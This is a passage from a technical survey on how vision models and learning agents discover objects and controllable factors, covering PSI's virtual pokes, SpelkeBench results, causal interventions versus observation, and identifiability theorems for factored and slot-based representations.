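Two points on the jar move in the same directions after the same pokes, so their affinity is high. A point on the jar and one on the plate respond to different pokes, so their affinity is close to zero. The affinity matrix contains the values for all pairs of points, and each row lists one point's affinity with all the others.

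To turn the matrix into masks, the program takes the poked point whose row has the highest average and applies Otsu's method to that row to get a first mask. It then averages the rows of all the poked points inside the mask and applies the method again, which smooths out the errors of any single poke. It removes those points from the list and repeats the process with the remaining points until none are left. Finally, it deletes near-duplicate masks. The masks can overlap, and they usually leave the walls and floor unassigned.

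A(u, v) equals A(v, u), so the matrix can't record one-way ties, such as the one between the plate and the napkin on it. Venkatesh and colleagues found that a poke at the bottom of a stack tends to produce one outline around everything resting on it. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026) therefore adds a separate calculation. For each pair of objects, a program estimates the probability w_ij that object j would move if object i did. An object's influence is its average w_ij over all the other objects.

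For example, moving the plate might shift the napkin with probability 0.9 and the jar with probability 0.1, which gives the plate an influence of 0.5. If moving the napkin shifts the plate with probability 0.1 and the jar with probability 0, the napkin's influence is 0.05. A program that has to clear the table without disturbing anything should take the napkin before the plate. The researchers use this rule to take stacks apart in simulation, one object at a time.

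### Scores on SpelkeBench

Most collections of labelled images outline things that have names, so they may include a patch of sky or outline a logo separately from its bottle. Venkatesh and colleagues built SpelkeBench to test whether models can find movable objects. They took 500 images from EntitySeg, a collection of labelled photographs, and removed outlines that did not fit the definition. They also drew new outlines on 50 images from a collection of robot recordings.

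In one test, each method receives a point on an object, usually its centre, and has to return the object's outline. PSI had a mean overlap of 0.681, compared with 0.623 for SAM2, a newer version of the Segment Anything Model, and 0.566 for the Flow Poke Transformer, which also predicts responses to pokes. PSI's lead of 0.058 over SAM2 has a standard error of 0.010, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike SAM2, PSI learned without human-approved outlines.

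SAM2 returns several masks for a point, since a click on a bottle could refer to the label or the whole bottle. The researchers used the mask with the highest confidence. This was the best of the three rules they tried (a random choice scored 0.590), but a click alone doesn't specify that the test is about things that move. The other test suggests that the right outline is often among the masks SAM2 returns.

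In that test, the methods receive no point and have to find every object. Precision is the share of a method's masks that match a labelled object, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the method finds. F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Mean overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM2 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| CutLER | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| ProMerge | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
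| Flow Poke Transformer | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| PSI | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

SAM2 found more of the objects than any other method and outlined them best, but it also returned many masks of labels, shadows and other regions that don't move by themselves. CutLER and ProMerge, which group image features learned without labels, returned fewer masks and had higher precision than PSI, but they tend to merge neighbouring objects of the same kind. PSI has the highest F1, though its lead of 0.02 over ProMerge is not statistically significant (p = 0.082). PSI clearly finds more objects than the other methods that learn without labels, but whether it gives the best overall list depends on how much false objects matter.

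PSI's overlap also falls, from 0.68 with a point to 0.57 without one. Venkatesh and colleagues saw the same drop with SpelkeNet, and suggest that the program sometimes pokes bad places or groups the responses badly.

Using eight pokes instead of one raised the mean overlap from 0.587 to 0.679, while drawing eight samples of the response to a single poke raised it only to 0.645. This fits the formula for D, because repeated samples of one poke can't cancel motion that always runs in the same direction as that poke. Filling in the flow step by step mattered less than adding pokes. The score was 0.641 with all places drawn at once and 0.672 with 64 steps. The paper reports both 0.679 and 0.672 for what appears to be the same setting, so differences of less than 0.01 mean little.

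Even a version of PSI with 100 million parameters, a seventieth of the full size, scored 0.617, about level with SAM2.

A separate test asks the program to find the part of a jointed object that moves in response to a particular poke. For example, a poke that closes a laptop should move the lid but not the base. On DragAMove, a set of such cases, PSI had an overlap of 0.410, against 0.287 for the Flow Poke Transformer and 0.073 for a third system. PSI's score was well below its score for whole objects. As with the jar and its lid, what counts as one object depends on the action, because lifting the laptop moves the lid and base together, while closing it moves only the lid.

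PSI's outlines also seem useful for editing photographs. In 3DEditBench, a program has to show a photographed object in a new position, and the score includes how well the moved object overlaps its correct place. With the same editing model, PSI's outlines gave an overlap of 0.776 and SAM2's gave 0.633. This is good evidence for PSI's outlines because the comparison depends on where the object should end up, not on anyone's opinion of what counts as an object.

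### Who decided what can move

SpelkeBench defines objects by what would move together when poked, but no one physically tested the objects in its photographs. For the EntitySeg images, its makers first removed background such as sky and ground, then objects they judged "functionally immovable", including kitchen sinks, traffic signs and large fixtures. Finally, they selected images whose remaining outlines all fitted the definition.

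The makers judged what moves under the forces that people ordinarily use at home or in the street, although a plumber can take out a kitchen sink and a car can knock over a traffic sign. This standard is reasonable for a household robot, but a different set of actions would give different answers. The shelf bolted to the wall would presumably count as immovable, like the sinks, so a method that outlined it would lose precision.

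The training videos also feature many things that people pick up, throw and ride. The researchers searched the internet for human actions, sports and product reviews, and kept clips with a minimum amount of motion. They added standard video collections, including robot recordings. PSI learned from these videos what people usually move, and the benchmark's makers applied their own sense of the same thing. A high score therefore shows that PSI's outlines match the makers' judgment. It is weaker evidence that each outlined region would move as a unit if someone pushed it, especially for things that people could move but rarely do.

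The same tendency affects where the program pokes. The formula for P_motion gives the probability that a place is about to move, which is how Kotar and colleagues describe it. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* instead describes it as a map of what would move if someone interacted with it. Kotar and colleagues found that the values are far lower in still scenes than in scenes already in motion, and that a dog's head gets a higher value than its body. A sleeping dog may therefore get a higher value than a loose brick, although the brick is easier to move. If the brick's value falls below the threshold, the program never pokes it and leaves it off the list.

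### Seeing a motion and causing it

When a robot pushes a block, it causes the block's motion. A virtual poke only gives the model the information that a point has moved, and the model predicts what else tends to happen in videos where that point moves. This prediction can differ from what a real push would cause. Kotar and colleagues write a virtual poke in the notation for an intervention, do(), but add that the model always treats its inputs as "observed evidence". The same is true of any model that learns only to predict recorded video.

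The two blocks on a tray show how a model's response to a simulated push can differ from the result of a real one. Suppose that, in videos of scenes like this one, somebody moves the tray 30% of the time and carries both blocks along. In another 10%, somebody moves the left block alone, and otherwise nothing moves. The left block moves in 40% of the videos, and in three quarters of those the right block moves too. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will therefore show the right block moving 75% of the time when the left one is poked. If a person reached in and pushed the left block, the right one would move only if the tray happened to be moving already, which has a 30% chance regardless of the push.

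In general, let X be the photograph, M the motion at the poked point, Y the motion somewhere else, and u a possible hidden cause that could move both places, such as a hand under the tray. Then

Pr(Y | X, M = m) = Σ Pr(Y | X, m, u) Pr(u | X, m)

Pr(Y | X, do(M = m)) = Σ Pr(Y | X, m, u) Pr(u | X)

with both sums over u. The top line is what the model estimates, and the bottom line describes a real push, provided that Y is not itself a cause of M. They differ only in the last term. Seeing the left block move makes it more likely that someone is moving the tray, while pushing the left block doesn't.

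The two lines agree when the cause of the motion makes no difference to what follows. This is roughly true within a rigid object. If the front of the jar slides to the right, the back slides with it, whatever moved it. Virtual pokes should therefore be reliable for deciding that the parts of a solid object belong together, but less reliable for deciding that two objects are separate if people usually move them together.

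Averaging over directions doesn't solve this. It removes the walking cat because the cat's path is unrelated to the poke. But a tray carries both blocks with it whichever way it moves, so the right block follows the left in 75% of samples and gets a D of 0.75. Under real pushes, its average would be zero. A cut-off that separates 1 from 0 could easily group the right block with the left.

A program can remove a common cause of motion by holding it fixed. It can set camera motion to zero, for example, because the models received camera motion as an input for some of the training videos. The still patches in the work of Bear and colleagues can do the same for a tray. If the program specifies that the tray is still, the model should leave the right block where it is. However, a person or a procedure has to choose the tray. Bear and colleagues' automatic procedure puts still patches on places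 that respond to different pokes than the target does, and a tray that nearly always moves with its blocks would not meet that criterion.

A better predictor would not remove the problem either. Bear and colleagues point out that lifeless objects rarely move unless a hand or something else moves them, and that such ambiguities get worse as the model predicts more accurately how scenes change. The model in the tray example made no errors. More videos of the same sort would not help. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, makes this point about video models in general, noting that larger collections of observations show what happens together, whereas interventions show which changes cause others. Footage of people moving blocks one at a time would help, because it would weaken the link between the blocks.

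In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) tested a more direct remedy in simulation. They saved the exact state of a simulated world and ran it forward twice, once with an action and once without, keeping everything else the same, so that any difference between the runs was caused by the action. In one test, the world had four linked objects and three irrelevant variables that usually changed along with the action because of a hidden common cause. A model had to pick the one thing the action affected directly, and it chose an irrelevant variable in every test case. After training on which variable first differed between the paired runs, it chose correctly in 99.95% of cases.

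The models with the lowest prediction error in that test could not represent where the action entered, so accurate prediction did not indicate this ability. The researchers also trained models on images. Training on the differences between paired runs reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with a model given the same runs as separate examples. These are small simulated worlds, and the method requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. Internet video never shows the same moment twice with one thing changed. *CAER* (2026) trains video models by comparing their predictions with and without an action, but acknowledges that this contrast is not strictly an intervention.

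*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine ordinary video generators predict the effects of changing one object in a scene. It used 50 simulated scenes with chains of collisions, plus altered versions in which one object was deleted, moved, resized or given a different mass. The models' predictions rarely matched the changes in the simulator. The models also disturbed motion that should have stayed the same, and the best overlap for this unchanged motion was only about 0.25 to 0.30.

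This seems to count against simulated pushes, but it doesn't show that hidden common causes are to blame. The same models did poorly on the unaltered scenes, where the average overlap between predicted and true regions of motion was 0.194. In a sample of 90 predictions, 84% of the earliest failures were basic ones, such as an object changing identity or an event not happening. PSI was not among the nine models, and its task is much simpler because it predicts one short motion rather than a chain of collisions.

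A program can also intervene properly by building a simulator of the scene instead of using a video model. *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds one from a video. To find out what would have happened without a certain billiard ball, the agent fits the simulator to the balls' motion, deletes that ball, and runs the simulation again. It correctly answered 75% of the "what if" questions in a standard benchmark on colliding objects, compared with 51% for GPT-5.5 working directly from video frames. On the "what if" questions in a second benchmark, which included fluids and cloth, it scored 6 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5.

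The deletion is a real intervention within the simulator, because it removes only the chosen ball and leaves the laws of motion unchanged. But the agent uses vision tools to outline the objects before it builds the simulator, so the simulator starts with a list of objects. If those tools outline a jar and its lid as a single solid, no push inside the simulation will separate them.

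## How a learning agent finds what it can control separately

Robots and video models find objects by looking for parts of an image that move together. A reinforcement-learning agent can instead use its actions to look for features of the world that it can change one at a time. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each new state, and a policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Most agents receive a reward for completing a task, but an agent can explore without one.

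The agent usually sees only an image of the state. When it pushes a jar across the table, hundreds of pixels change, although only the jar's position is different. An encoder, a neural network that turns the image into a short list of numbers, has to find features that change as simply as the state does. A controllable factor is a feature that the agent can change while leaving the others nearly unchanged. The jar's distance from the left edge of the table could be one.

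### Rewarding a policy for changing one feature

An autoencoder trains its encoder by having a second network, the decoder, redraw the image from the encoder's features. Suppose only the jar moves, and its position on the table is (x, y). The decoder can redraw the scene equally well from x and y or from x + y and x − y, so training for accurate redrawing doesn't favor either pair of features.

Thomas, Pondard, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Factors*, used the agent's actions to choose between such pairs. They gave each feature f_k its own policy π_k, and rewarded the policy when most of the total change fell on that feature. Their name for this reward is selectivity:

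sel(s, a, k) = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σ_j |f_j(s′) − f_j(s)| ]

The numerator is the change in the paired feature, the denominator is the change in all the features added together, and E is the average over the states that could follow.

If a push moves the jar one unit to the right, x changes by 1 and y by 0, so the policy paired with x scores 1/(1 + 0) = 1. The same push changes both x + y and x − y by 1, so with those features no policy could score more than 1/2. Training therefore favours x and y. If the push also knocks the plate, so that the jar moves three units and the plate one, the score for the jar's feature is 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4.

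The coordinates an agent learns depend on its action set, even when the jar and the table are the same. An agent that could push only diagonally might move the jar one unit right and one unit back in a single action, which changes x + y by 2 and leaves x − y unchanged. This agent would learn x + y and x − y, because they score 1 while x and y score 1/2.

The full objective combines selectivity with the redrawing error, and the encoder, decoder and policies all train together to minimise

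redrawing error − λ Σ_k E[ Σ_a π_k(a | s) sel(s, a, k) ]

where λ sets the weight of selectivity.

In the simplest test, the agent moved a small square in four directions on a 12-by-12-pixel grid. After training, two of the four features tracked the square's horizontal position and the other two its vertical position. A plain autoencoder redrew the square properly but did not separate the coordinates. The method still worked when the environment ignored or randomised up to half of the actions. A second test had two handwritten digits and eight actions, four for each digit. The researchers left out the redrawing error, and selectivity alone recovered the four coordinates, though more slowly.

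A fixed list of features suits a world that always contains the same things. For scenes that vary, a network can instead generate a vector φ for each factor it finds, such as the light in a room that has a switch. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, scored this version with a logarithm:

S(h, φ) = E[ log( A(h′, h, φ) / average of A(h′, h, φ′) over factors φ′ ) ]

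Here h and h′ are the features before and after the policy acts, and A measures how well the change between them matches a given factor. The average score is a lower bound on the mutual information between the chosen factor and the outcome, which is how much one could infer about the factor from the outcome.

In a small maze, Thomas and colleagues gave the agent a second "up" action and a combined "down and left" action on top of the usual four. The encoder assigned both "up" actions to the same factor and formed no separate factor for the combined action, so the number of factors doesn't simply follow the number of actions. But training was unstable and often produced fewer factors than the maze had. They suggest that the independence requirement may be too strict.

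Selectivity also counts change that the agent did not cause. If a clock on the wall advances by one unit per step, pushing the jar by one unit scores only 1/2, even though the push did not affect the clock.

### Comparing each action with doing nothing

In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) deal with the clock by comparing what happens after an action with what happens when the agent does nothing. They illustrate their method, Action-Controllable Factorization, with a desk lamp that has two switches, one that turns it on or off and one that changes its colour between warm and cold. The lamp also occasionally flickers or changes colour by itself. The method leaves out the lamp's weight and shape because the agent cannot control them.

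Let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. The method assumes that an action changes the behaviour of a few factors and leaves the rest to evolve as they would under a₀. For the power switch a, this gives

T(s′ | s, a) = T(power′ | s, a) × T(colour′ | s, a₀)

Dividing by the transition function for doing nothing cancels the colour term:

T(s′ | s, a) / T(s′ | s, a₀) = T(power′ | s, a) / T(power′ | s, a₀)

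Suppose the lamp flips on or off by itself in 2% of steps and changes colour by itself in 5%, while pressing the power switch flips it 98% of the time. If the lamp flips and the colour stays the same, the ratio of that outcome's probability with the press to its probability without is (0.98 × 0.95)/(0.02 × 0.95) = 49. If the colour also changes, the ratio is (0.98 × 0.05)/(0.02 × 0.05), which is also 49 because the colour term cancels and only the power affects the result.

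The ratio is the same whether it is computed from states or from the pixels the agent sees. Turning a state into an image stretches or squeezes the space of possibilities, which multiplies the probability density by some factor. That factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels too.

To estimate the ratio, the program trains a classifier for each action to tell, from the features before and after a step, whether the agent took that action. The classifier's output is a sum of terms, one from each feature. Two further losses keep the features informative without requiring the program to reconstruct the image. One trains it to predict the action from the two states, and the other trains it to pick out the true next state from a batch of false ones.

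The training doesn't match this argument, because the power switch's classifier gets steps with every other action as negative examples, including presses of the colour switch. A change of colour is then evidence that the agent pressed the other switch, so the ratio no longer isolates the power. If the three actions are equally common and the colour switch also works 98% of the time, the ideal ratio is about 96 when the lamp flips without changing colour and about 5 when it flips and changes colour.

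### What the theorem requires

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove identifiability, which means that any model that meets certain conditions recovers the true variables, up to relabelling and reversible rescaling. The true states must form a connected continuous space, and smooth, reversible functions must link states to images and images to features. For every factor, at least one action must have an effect that differs from the factor's natural behaviour. The model must also estimate the transitions correctly. Finally, the sparsity condition requires the difference between each action and doing nothing to depend on at most one learned feature.

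A lamp with continuous dials for brightness s₁ and colour s₂ shows how the proof works. Let r be the logarithm of the ratio for the brightness dial, and let z₁ and z₂ be the learned features. By the chain rule,

∂r/∂s₂ = (∂z₁/∂s₂)(∂r/∂z₁) + (∂z₂/∂s₂)(∂r/∂z₂)

The left side is zero because the brightness dial doesn't affect the colour. By sparsity, r depends on only one learned feature, say z₁, so the last term is also zero. Since ∂r/∂z₁ is not zero, ∂z₁/∂s₂ must be zero, so z₁ does not change with the colour. The same argument for the colour dial shows that z₂ does not change with the brightness. Connectedness prevents the features from swapping roles elsewhere in the space.

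The proof depends mainly on sparsity, a condition that the solution found by training may or may not meet. The researchers conjecture that their classifiers encourage sparsity by competing to explain what makes each action distinct, but they do not prove this. The proof also needs, for every factor, an action that affects that factor alone. If every action that moves the jar also moves the lid, the theorem gives no way to separate them.

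### Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey

The tests used 32-by-32-pixel images from three simple games. For each learned feature and true variable, the researchers measured R², the share of the variable's variation that a small network could predict from the feature. They matched features to variables as well as possible and averaged R² over the matched pairs. A perfect result would be an average of 1 for the matched pairs and values near 0 for the unmatched pairs. The theorem covers continuous states, so it does not strictly apply to these games, whose states are grids.

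In Taxi, the agent drives a cab around a five-by-five grid and carries a passenger. The passenger moves only inside the cab, so their positions are not fully independent. Action-Controllable Factorization still separated the two positions better than the three comparison methods did. In FourRooms, the agent can turn as well as move, so "forward" changes its horizontal position when it faces east and its vertical position when it faces north. All the other methods had difficulty with this, especially one that assumes each action always affects the same variables.

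DoorKey adds a key and a locked door. The door does not move during an episode, and the method did not identify its vertical position. One of the rival methods partly identified it, because that method also uses how variables depend on each other over time. The agent has to see where the door is to open it, so a variable can matter to an agent that cannot control it.

The average matched R² in DoorKey was 0.565, with a standard deviation of 0.042 over five training runs. It was well short of 1 partly because the average includes the door's position. Without the classifiers that compare actions, the score was 0.508, with a standard deviation of 0.077, so their contribution is hard to distinguish from chance. Without the loss for picking out the true next state, the score fell to 0.199. The comparison with doing nothing is the clearest idea in the method, but this test gives little evidence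 that it accounts for most of the score.

### Keeping only what matters for control

AC-State, which Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) present in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, separates everything that matters for control from everything that doesn't, but it doesn't divide what matters into factors. An obstacle that blocks a robot's arm matters for control even if the robot can't move it, while a television playing in the background doesn't.

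The encoder sees one image from now and another from k steps later, and a classifier has to predict the first action the agent took in between. The loss is

−log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k)

where x_t is the image at time t and f(x_t) is the encoder's label for it. Among all the encoders that predict as well as possible, the method selects the one with the fewest labels. The television's picture doesn't help to predict the agent's action, so there is no reason to spend labels on it.

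An encoder that looks only one step ahead can give distant positions the same label. In a long corridor, it could label the positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a classifier could still tell every step left from every step right. But three steps left and three steps right end on the same label, so asking the classifier to identify the first of three steps from the start and end labels exposes the mistake. Lamb and colleagues saw this error on a real robot arm with nine positions, where the one-step method merged three that were far apart.

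AC-State recovered all nine positions of the arm from 14,000 images, collected over six hours beside a television, flashing lights and people walking past. A decoder trained to redraw the scene from AC-State's labels put the arm in the right place and left the television blank. In another test, nine agents moved through nine identical mazes. The agents looked and behaved the same, so appearance could not distinguish them. After 3,000 steps, AC-State had learned the position of the one agent whose actions it received, and ignored the other eight.

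The proof assumes that the irrelevant part of the world evolves independently of the agent, that the relevant part responds to actions without randomness, and that the agent ignores the irrelevant part when choosing actions. It also assumes a finite number of relevant states. Lamb and colleagues concede that this makes scenes with several objects infeasible. If a robot can put each of ten objects in any of 100 places, there are 100¹⁰ arrangements, and the method needs a separate label for each, while a representation with ten separate parts would need to record only ten positions.

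Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found a mistake in the guarantee. Lamb and colleagues had claimed that looking D steps ahead is enough, where D is the most steps the agent ever needs to get from one state to another. In the worst case, the number of steps it must look ahead grows with the square of D. If the world's dynamics are not periodic, 2D² + D steps are enough, which is 21 steps for D = 3.

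If the world has a fixed rhythm, even an unlimited number of steps may not be enough. For example, a start square might have two one-way loops, left and right, each passing through two more squares before returning to the start. Only the agent's choice at the start affects where it goes. To predict that choice, the classifier needs a label that identifies the loop the agent is in, but not how far along it is, because the classifier is also given the number of steps that have passed. AC-State therefore merges the two squares of each loop, and its labels can't show whether the next step leads back to the start. Levine and colleagues fix this by adding a model trained to predict the next label from the current label and the action.

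### Telling variables apart by which actions affect them

An agent doesn't need a separate action for every variable. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, show that an agent can identify variables from the pattern of actions that affect them, even if nobody tells it which action affects what. They assume that each variable has two ways of behaving, one when the agent interacts with it and one when it does not. A 1 in this table marks an interaction:

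| Variable | Do nothing | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fan | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Radio | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No button affects the radio alone, but its row differs from the other two, and that is enough. The method requires each variable to have a distinct interaction pattern. A row can't be constant, match another row, or be another row's exact reverse.

These rules determine how many actions the agent needs. With m actions, there are 2^m possible rows. Two are constant and can't be used. The rest form pairs of opposites, and only one row from each pair is usable, which leaves 2^(m−1) − 1 rows. Three actions can therefore distinguish three variables, four can distinguish seven, and five can distinguish fifteen. Distinguishing n variables takes at least floor(log₂ n) + 2 actions, counting "do nothing" as one. For 1,000 variables, that minimum is 11. An earlier method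 needed 2n + 1 actions, or 2,001.

This low number holds only if the effect of an action does not depend on the current state. When it does, as when a robot's arm hits a cube only if the cube is in its path, the agent may need many more actions. The effects of the interactions on the variables must also vary enough, either in their shape or in how they depend on the previous state.

The assumption of two behaviours rules out mixtures such as x + y. Suppose one interaction raises the average of x from 0 to 1, and another does the same for y. The average of x + y is then 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the agent performs neither interaction, one or both. The average of x − y is 1 if the agent performs only the first, −1 if it performs only the second, and 0 otherwise. Each mixture has three possible averages, so no single yes-or-no variable can describe it.

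In tests with coloured tiles, Lippe and colleagues used the minimum number of actions, four for six variables and five for nine, and still recovered the variables accurately. In a simulated kitchen with 18 variables spread over nine objects, their method's average matched R² was 0.96, compared with 0.63 for the best of three other methods. Most of the remaining error came from an egg and a plate, the only two objects the agent could pick up. It could hold only one at a time, and they could not occupy the same place, so their positions were related in the data and the method did not fully separate them.

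### Finding which variable affects which

Once an agent has a list of variables, it can try to learn how they affect each other. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares acting with watching for this task, using a simulated chain of seven variables: a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a light. From 6,000 images, the program found which variables were directly linked but could not determine the direction of any of the six links.

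Different causal structures can produce the same statistical pattern. If A affects B and B affects C, then A and C vary together, but A gives no further information about C once B is known. The same is true if the chain runs from C to A, or if B affects both. As with the videos of blocks on a tray, more observations of the same kind would not show which structure is correct. If someone sets B by hand and C changes while A does not, that rules out the chain from C to A.

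Ding and colleagues gave one version of the program new images in which someone had set a chosen variable to a known value, and gave another version the same number of new images without interventions. In all three training runs, the version with interventions determined all six directions with 1,800 or 3,600 new images, while the other version determined none. The control is good because both versions shared the same encoder, the same original images and the same 896 earlier interventions used to calibrate it.

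The result was more stable under some procedures than others. In two companion experiments with new samples, the strategy of intervening where most directions were still open succeeded in only two of three runs. The simulation also calculated the responses from equations and then drew the scene, so no domino physically struck another.

More importantly for the question of objects, the training labels defined the variables in advance. They gave each variable's value and specified which of the encoder's features should represent it. The experiment is strong evidence that interventions can show how known variables affect each other, but it does not test whether an agent could have discovered that there were four dominoes.

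### Why a factor need not be an object

The two digits in *Independently Controllable Factors* had four controllable factors, because each digit could move horizontally and vertically. Selectivity doesn't show which factors belong to the same object. The agent can change the first digit's horizontal position without affecting either that digit's vertical position or the second digit. An encoder that paired the first digit's horizontal position with the second digit's vertical position, and treated the pair as one object, would score exactly as well as one that grouped the factors by digit.

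In other cases, several objects share one factor. A wall switch may turn on three ceiling lights, and an agent that has only the switch can't change one light without the others. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) tested this in *Sensorimotor World Models* with coloured dots on a white background. Their encoder could use up to 64 dimensions. They trained it to predict the next features from the action, and to recover the action from the features before and after it. They then counted how many dimensions the encoder had used.

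The encoder used four dimensions for two dots that moved separately. For two dots that always moved together under one command, it used two, the same as for a single dot. When the researchers added a dot that moved at random, outside the agent's control, the encoder did not represent it. The last scene had five dots: two that moved separately, a pair that moved together, and one that the agent could not control. The encoder used six dimensions, matching the number of independent directions of control, and no simple rule recovers the number of dots from that count.

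An agent could try to recover objects by grouping factors that respond to the same actions. In one *BISCUIT* test, a robot pushed a cube, and the cube's position, rotation and velocity all changed in the same collisions. Lippe and colleagues therefore treated them as a single variable with several dimensions, which in this case corresponds to the cube. But this rule would also merge the two dots that move together, and would split a microwave if one action opens its door and another turns it on.

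Location in the image is a better guide for things that move. The jar's horizontal and vertical positions affect the same patch of pixels, while the plate's position affects a different patch. Robots that group points by their motion already use this. Location helps less with a ceiling light, because the switch changes the brightness of the whole room. It also can't recover something the encoder has dropped, such as the dot that moved at random, even though that dot was as visible and as separate as the others. A later section discusses whether uncontrollable things like this are still objects.

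## Objects as independent parts of the process that produces a scene

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes objects as constituents of scenes that "in principle permit separate interventions". This definition doesn't mention any agent. The randomly moving dot that the encoder in *Sensorimotor World Models* dropped therefore counts as an object, because something could move it without moving the others.

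This definition rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the processes generating data are separate modules, and that no module affects another or gives information about it. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the principle with weather stations. Austrian and Swiss stations stand at different altitudes, so the two countries' temperature records differ, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. In a scene, the modules would include the objects, the lighting and the direction of view.

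The principle requires that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others.

### Why statistical independence is the wrong test

Many programs look for features that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that this approach fails for a fork and a knife. Suppose forks appear in 40% of kitchen photographs, knives in 40%, and both in 36%. If they were independent, both would appear in only 16%. Seeing a fork raises the chance of a knife from 40% to 90%, so a statistical test would show that they are dependent, even though anyone can pick up the fork and leave the knife.

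The test can also split a single object, since the colour of a car says little about where it is parked.

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, add that a single photograph can contain two objects but has no frequencies to measure, so independence within one scene has to be defined without them. One proposal is to write each mechanism as a string of bits and call two mechanisms independent if compressing them together saves no space over compressing them separately. No program can compute the shortest possible compression in general, so Brady and colleagues use the rank of a matrix instead.

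### One slot for each object

In their theory, a scene comes from several slots. A slot is a block of variables meant to describe exactly one object, such as the jar's horizontal position, vertical position and colour. A function f, the generator, turns the slots into a picture:

x = f(z₁, …, z_K)

Here z_k is the k-th slot and x is the list of pixel values. The generator must be smooth and reversible. The slots can have any statistical dependence on each other as long as every combination of values remains possible, so a fork and a knife can nearly always appear together and still have separate slots.

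The generator also has to meet two conditions. The first, compositionality, is that each pixel depends on at most one slot. The set of pixels that would change if slot k changed slightly, I_k(z), shares no pixels with I_j(z) for any other slot j. These sets can differ from scene to scene, because the jar covers different pixels when it moves.

Compositionality alone would let one large slot draw both the jar and the plate. The second condition, irreducibility, rules this out by requiring that no slot splits into independent parts. It uses the Jacobian, a matrix with a row for each pixel and a column for each variable, whose entries give how fast that pixel changes with that variable. The rank of a set of rows is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. Two groups of pixels, S₁ and S₂, are independent if

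rank(S₁ and S₂ together) = rank(S₁) + rank(S₂)

A slot is irreducible if, however one divides its pixels into two groups, the joint rank is less than the sum.

A small example has two variables, a and b, and two groups of two pixels. Each pair of numbers below gives a pixel's rate of change with respect to a and then b.

| | Two objects | One object |
|---|---|---|
| First group | (1, 0) and (2, 0) | (1, 0) and (2, 0) |
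| Second group | (0, 1) and (0, 3) | (3, 0) and (1, 0) |
| Rank of each group | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Joint rank | 2 | 1 |

In the middle column, a controls the first group and b the second, so drawing both groups takes two variables. In the last column, a controls both groups, and b affects only pixels elsewhere in the picture. One variable is enough to draw both groups, so the groups belong to the same object.

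A boundary can exist even when every variable affects every pixel. If the first group's rows are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the second group's are (1, −1) and (3, −3), each group has rank 1 and the two groups together have rank 2. The first group depends only on a + b and the second only on a − b, so there are two objects.

The same count works for the jar and its lid. Suppose they always move together but can have different colours. The jar's pixels have rank 3 (two for position and one for colour) and so do the lid's, but the joint rank is 4 because they share a position. Since 4 is less than 3 + 3 = 6, they are one object. If the scenes also include lids lying loose on the table, the lid has its own position, the joint rank rises to 6, and there are two objects.

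### Why a model must find the same objects

The theorem is about an autoencoder whose features are arranged in slots, and it applies when the true generator meets both conditions. If the model reconstructs every picture perfectly, its decoder is compositional, and its slots match the true ones in number and size, then each model slot describes one object and contains nothing about the others. The variables inside a slot may still be rescaled or mixed together. The theorem does not require object labels or actions.

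The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a scene contains a jar and a plate with three variables each, and the model has two slots of three variables each. Because the decoder is compositional, each pixel belongs to only one slot. The pixels of one slot can have a rank of at most 3, so the total rank across both slots is at most 6.

Suppose the model divides the jar's pixels between its two slots. Because the jar is irreducible, the ranks of the two pieces add up to more than 3, which means at least 4. The plate needs at least 3 more, for a total of at least 7, but the model has only 6 variables. The jar must therefore lie wholly in one slot, and so must the plate. They can't share a slot, because together they need 6 variables and a slot has only 3.

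This argument fails if the model has variables to spare. With eight variables per slot, it would have enough to split the jar. Most practical models have spare variables, because nobody knows in advance how many each object needs. Brady and colleagues also accept that real pictures often break compositionality. A pixel can depend on two objects if it lies on a glossy or translucent surface, or at the edge where one object hides another.

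They first tested the theorem on artificial data made to fit it, training 180 models on scenes of two, three or five slots. For each pixel, they measured how strongly it responded to each slot, multiplied the responses for every pair of slots, and added up the products. The total is zero only if the decoder is compositional. Models that kept both this total and the redrawing error low recovered the true slots well, even when the slots were correlated, while models that failed on either did worse. The scenes were lists of numbers rather than pictures, so the result mostly confirms that training can reach the solution the theorem describes.

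The second test used three existing kinds of model on pictures of two to four simple shapes. Again, recovery tended to improve as both quantities fell. Each slot had 16 variables, although a shape needed only five, and the slots contained some information about other objects, which the decoders seemed not to use. A model can therefore outline objects cleanly even when their slots also contain information about other objects.

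### Objects that change each other's appearance

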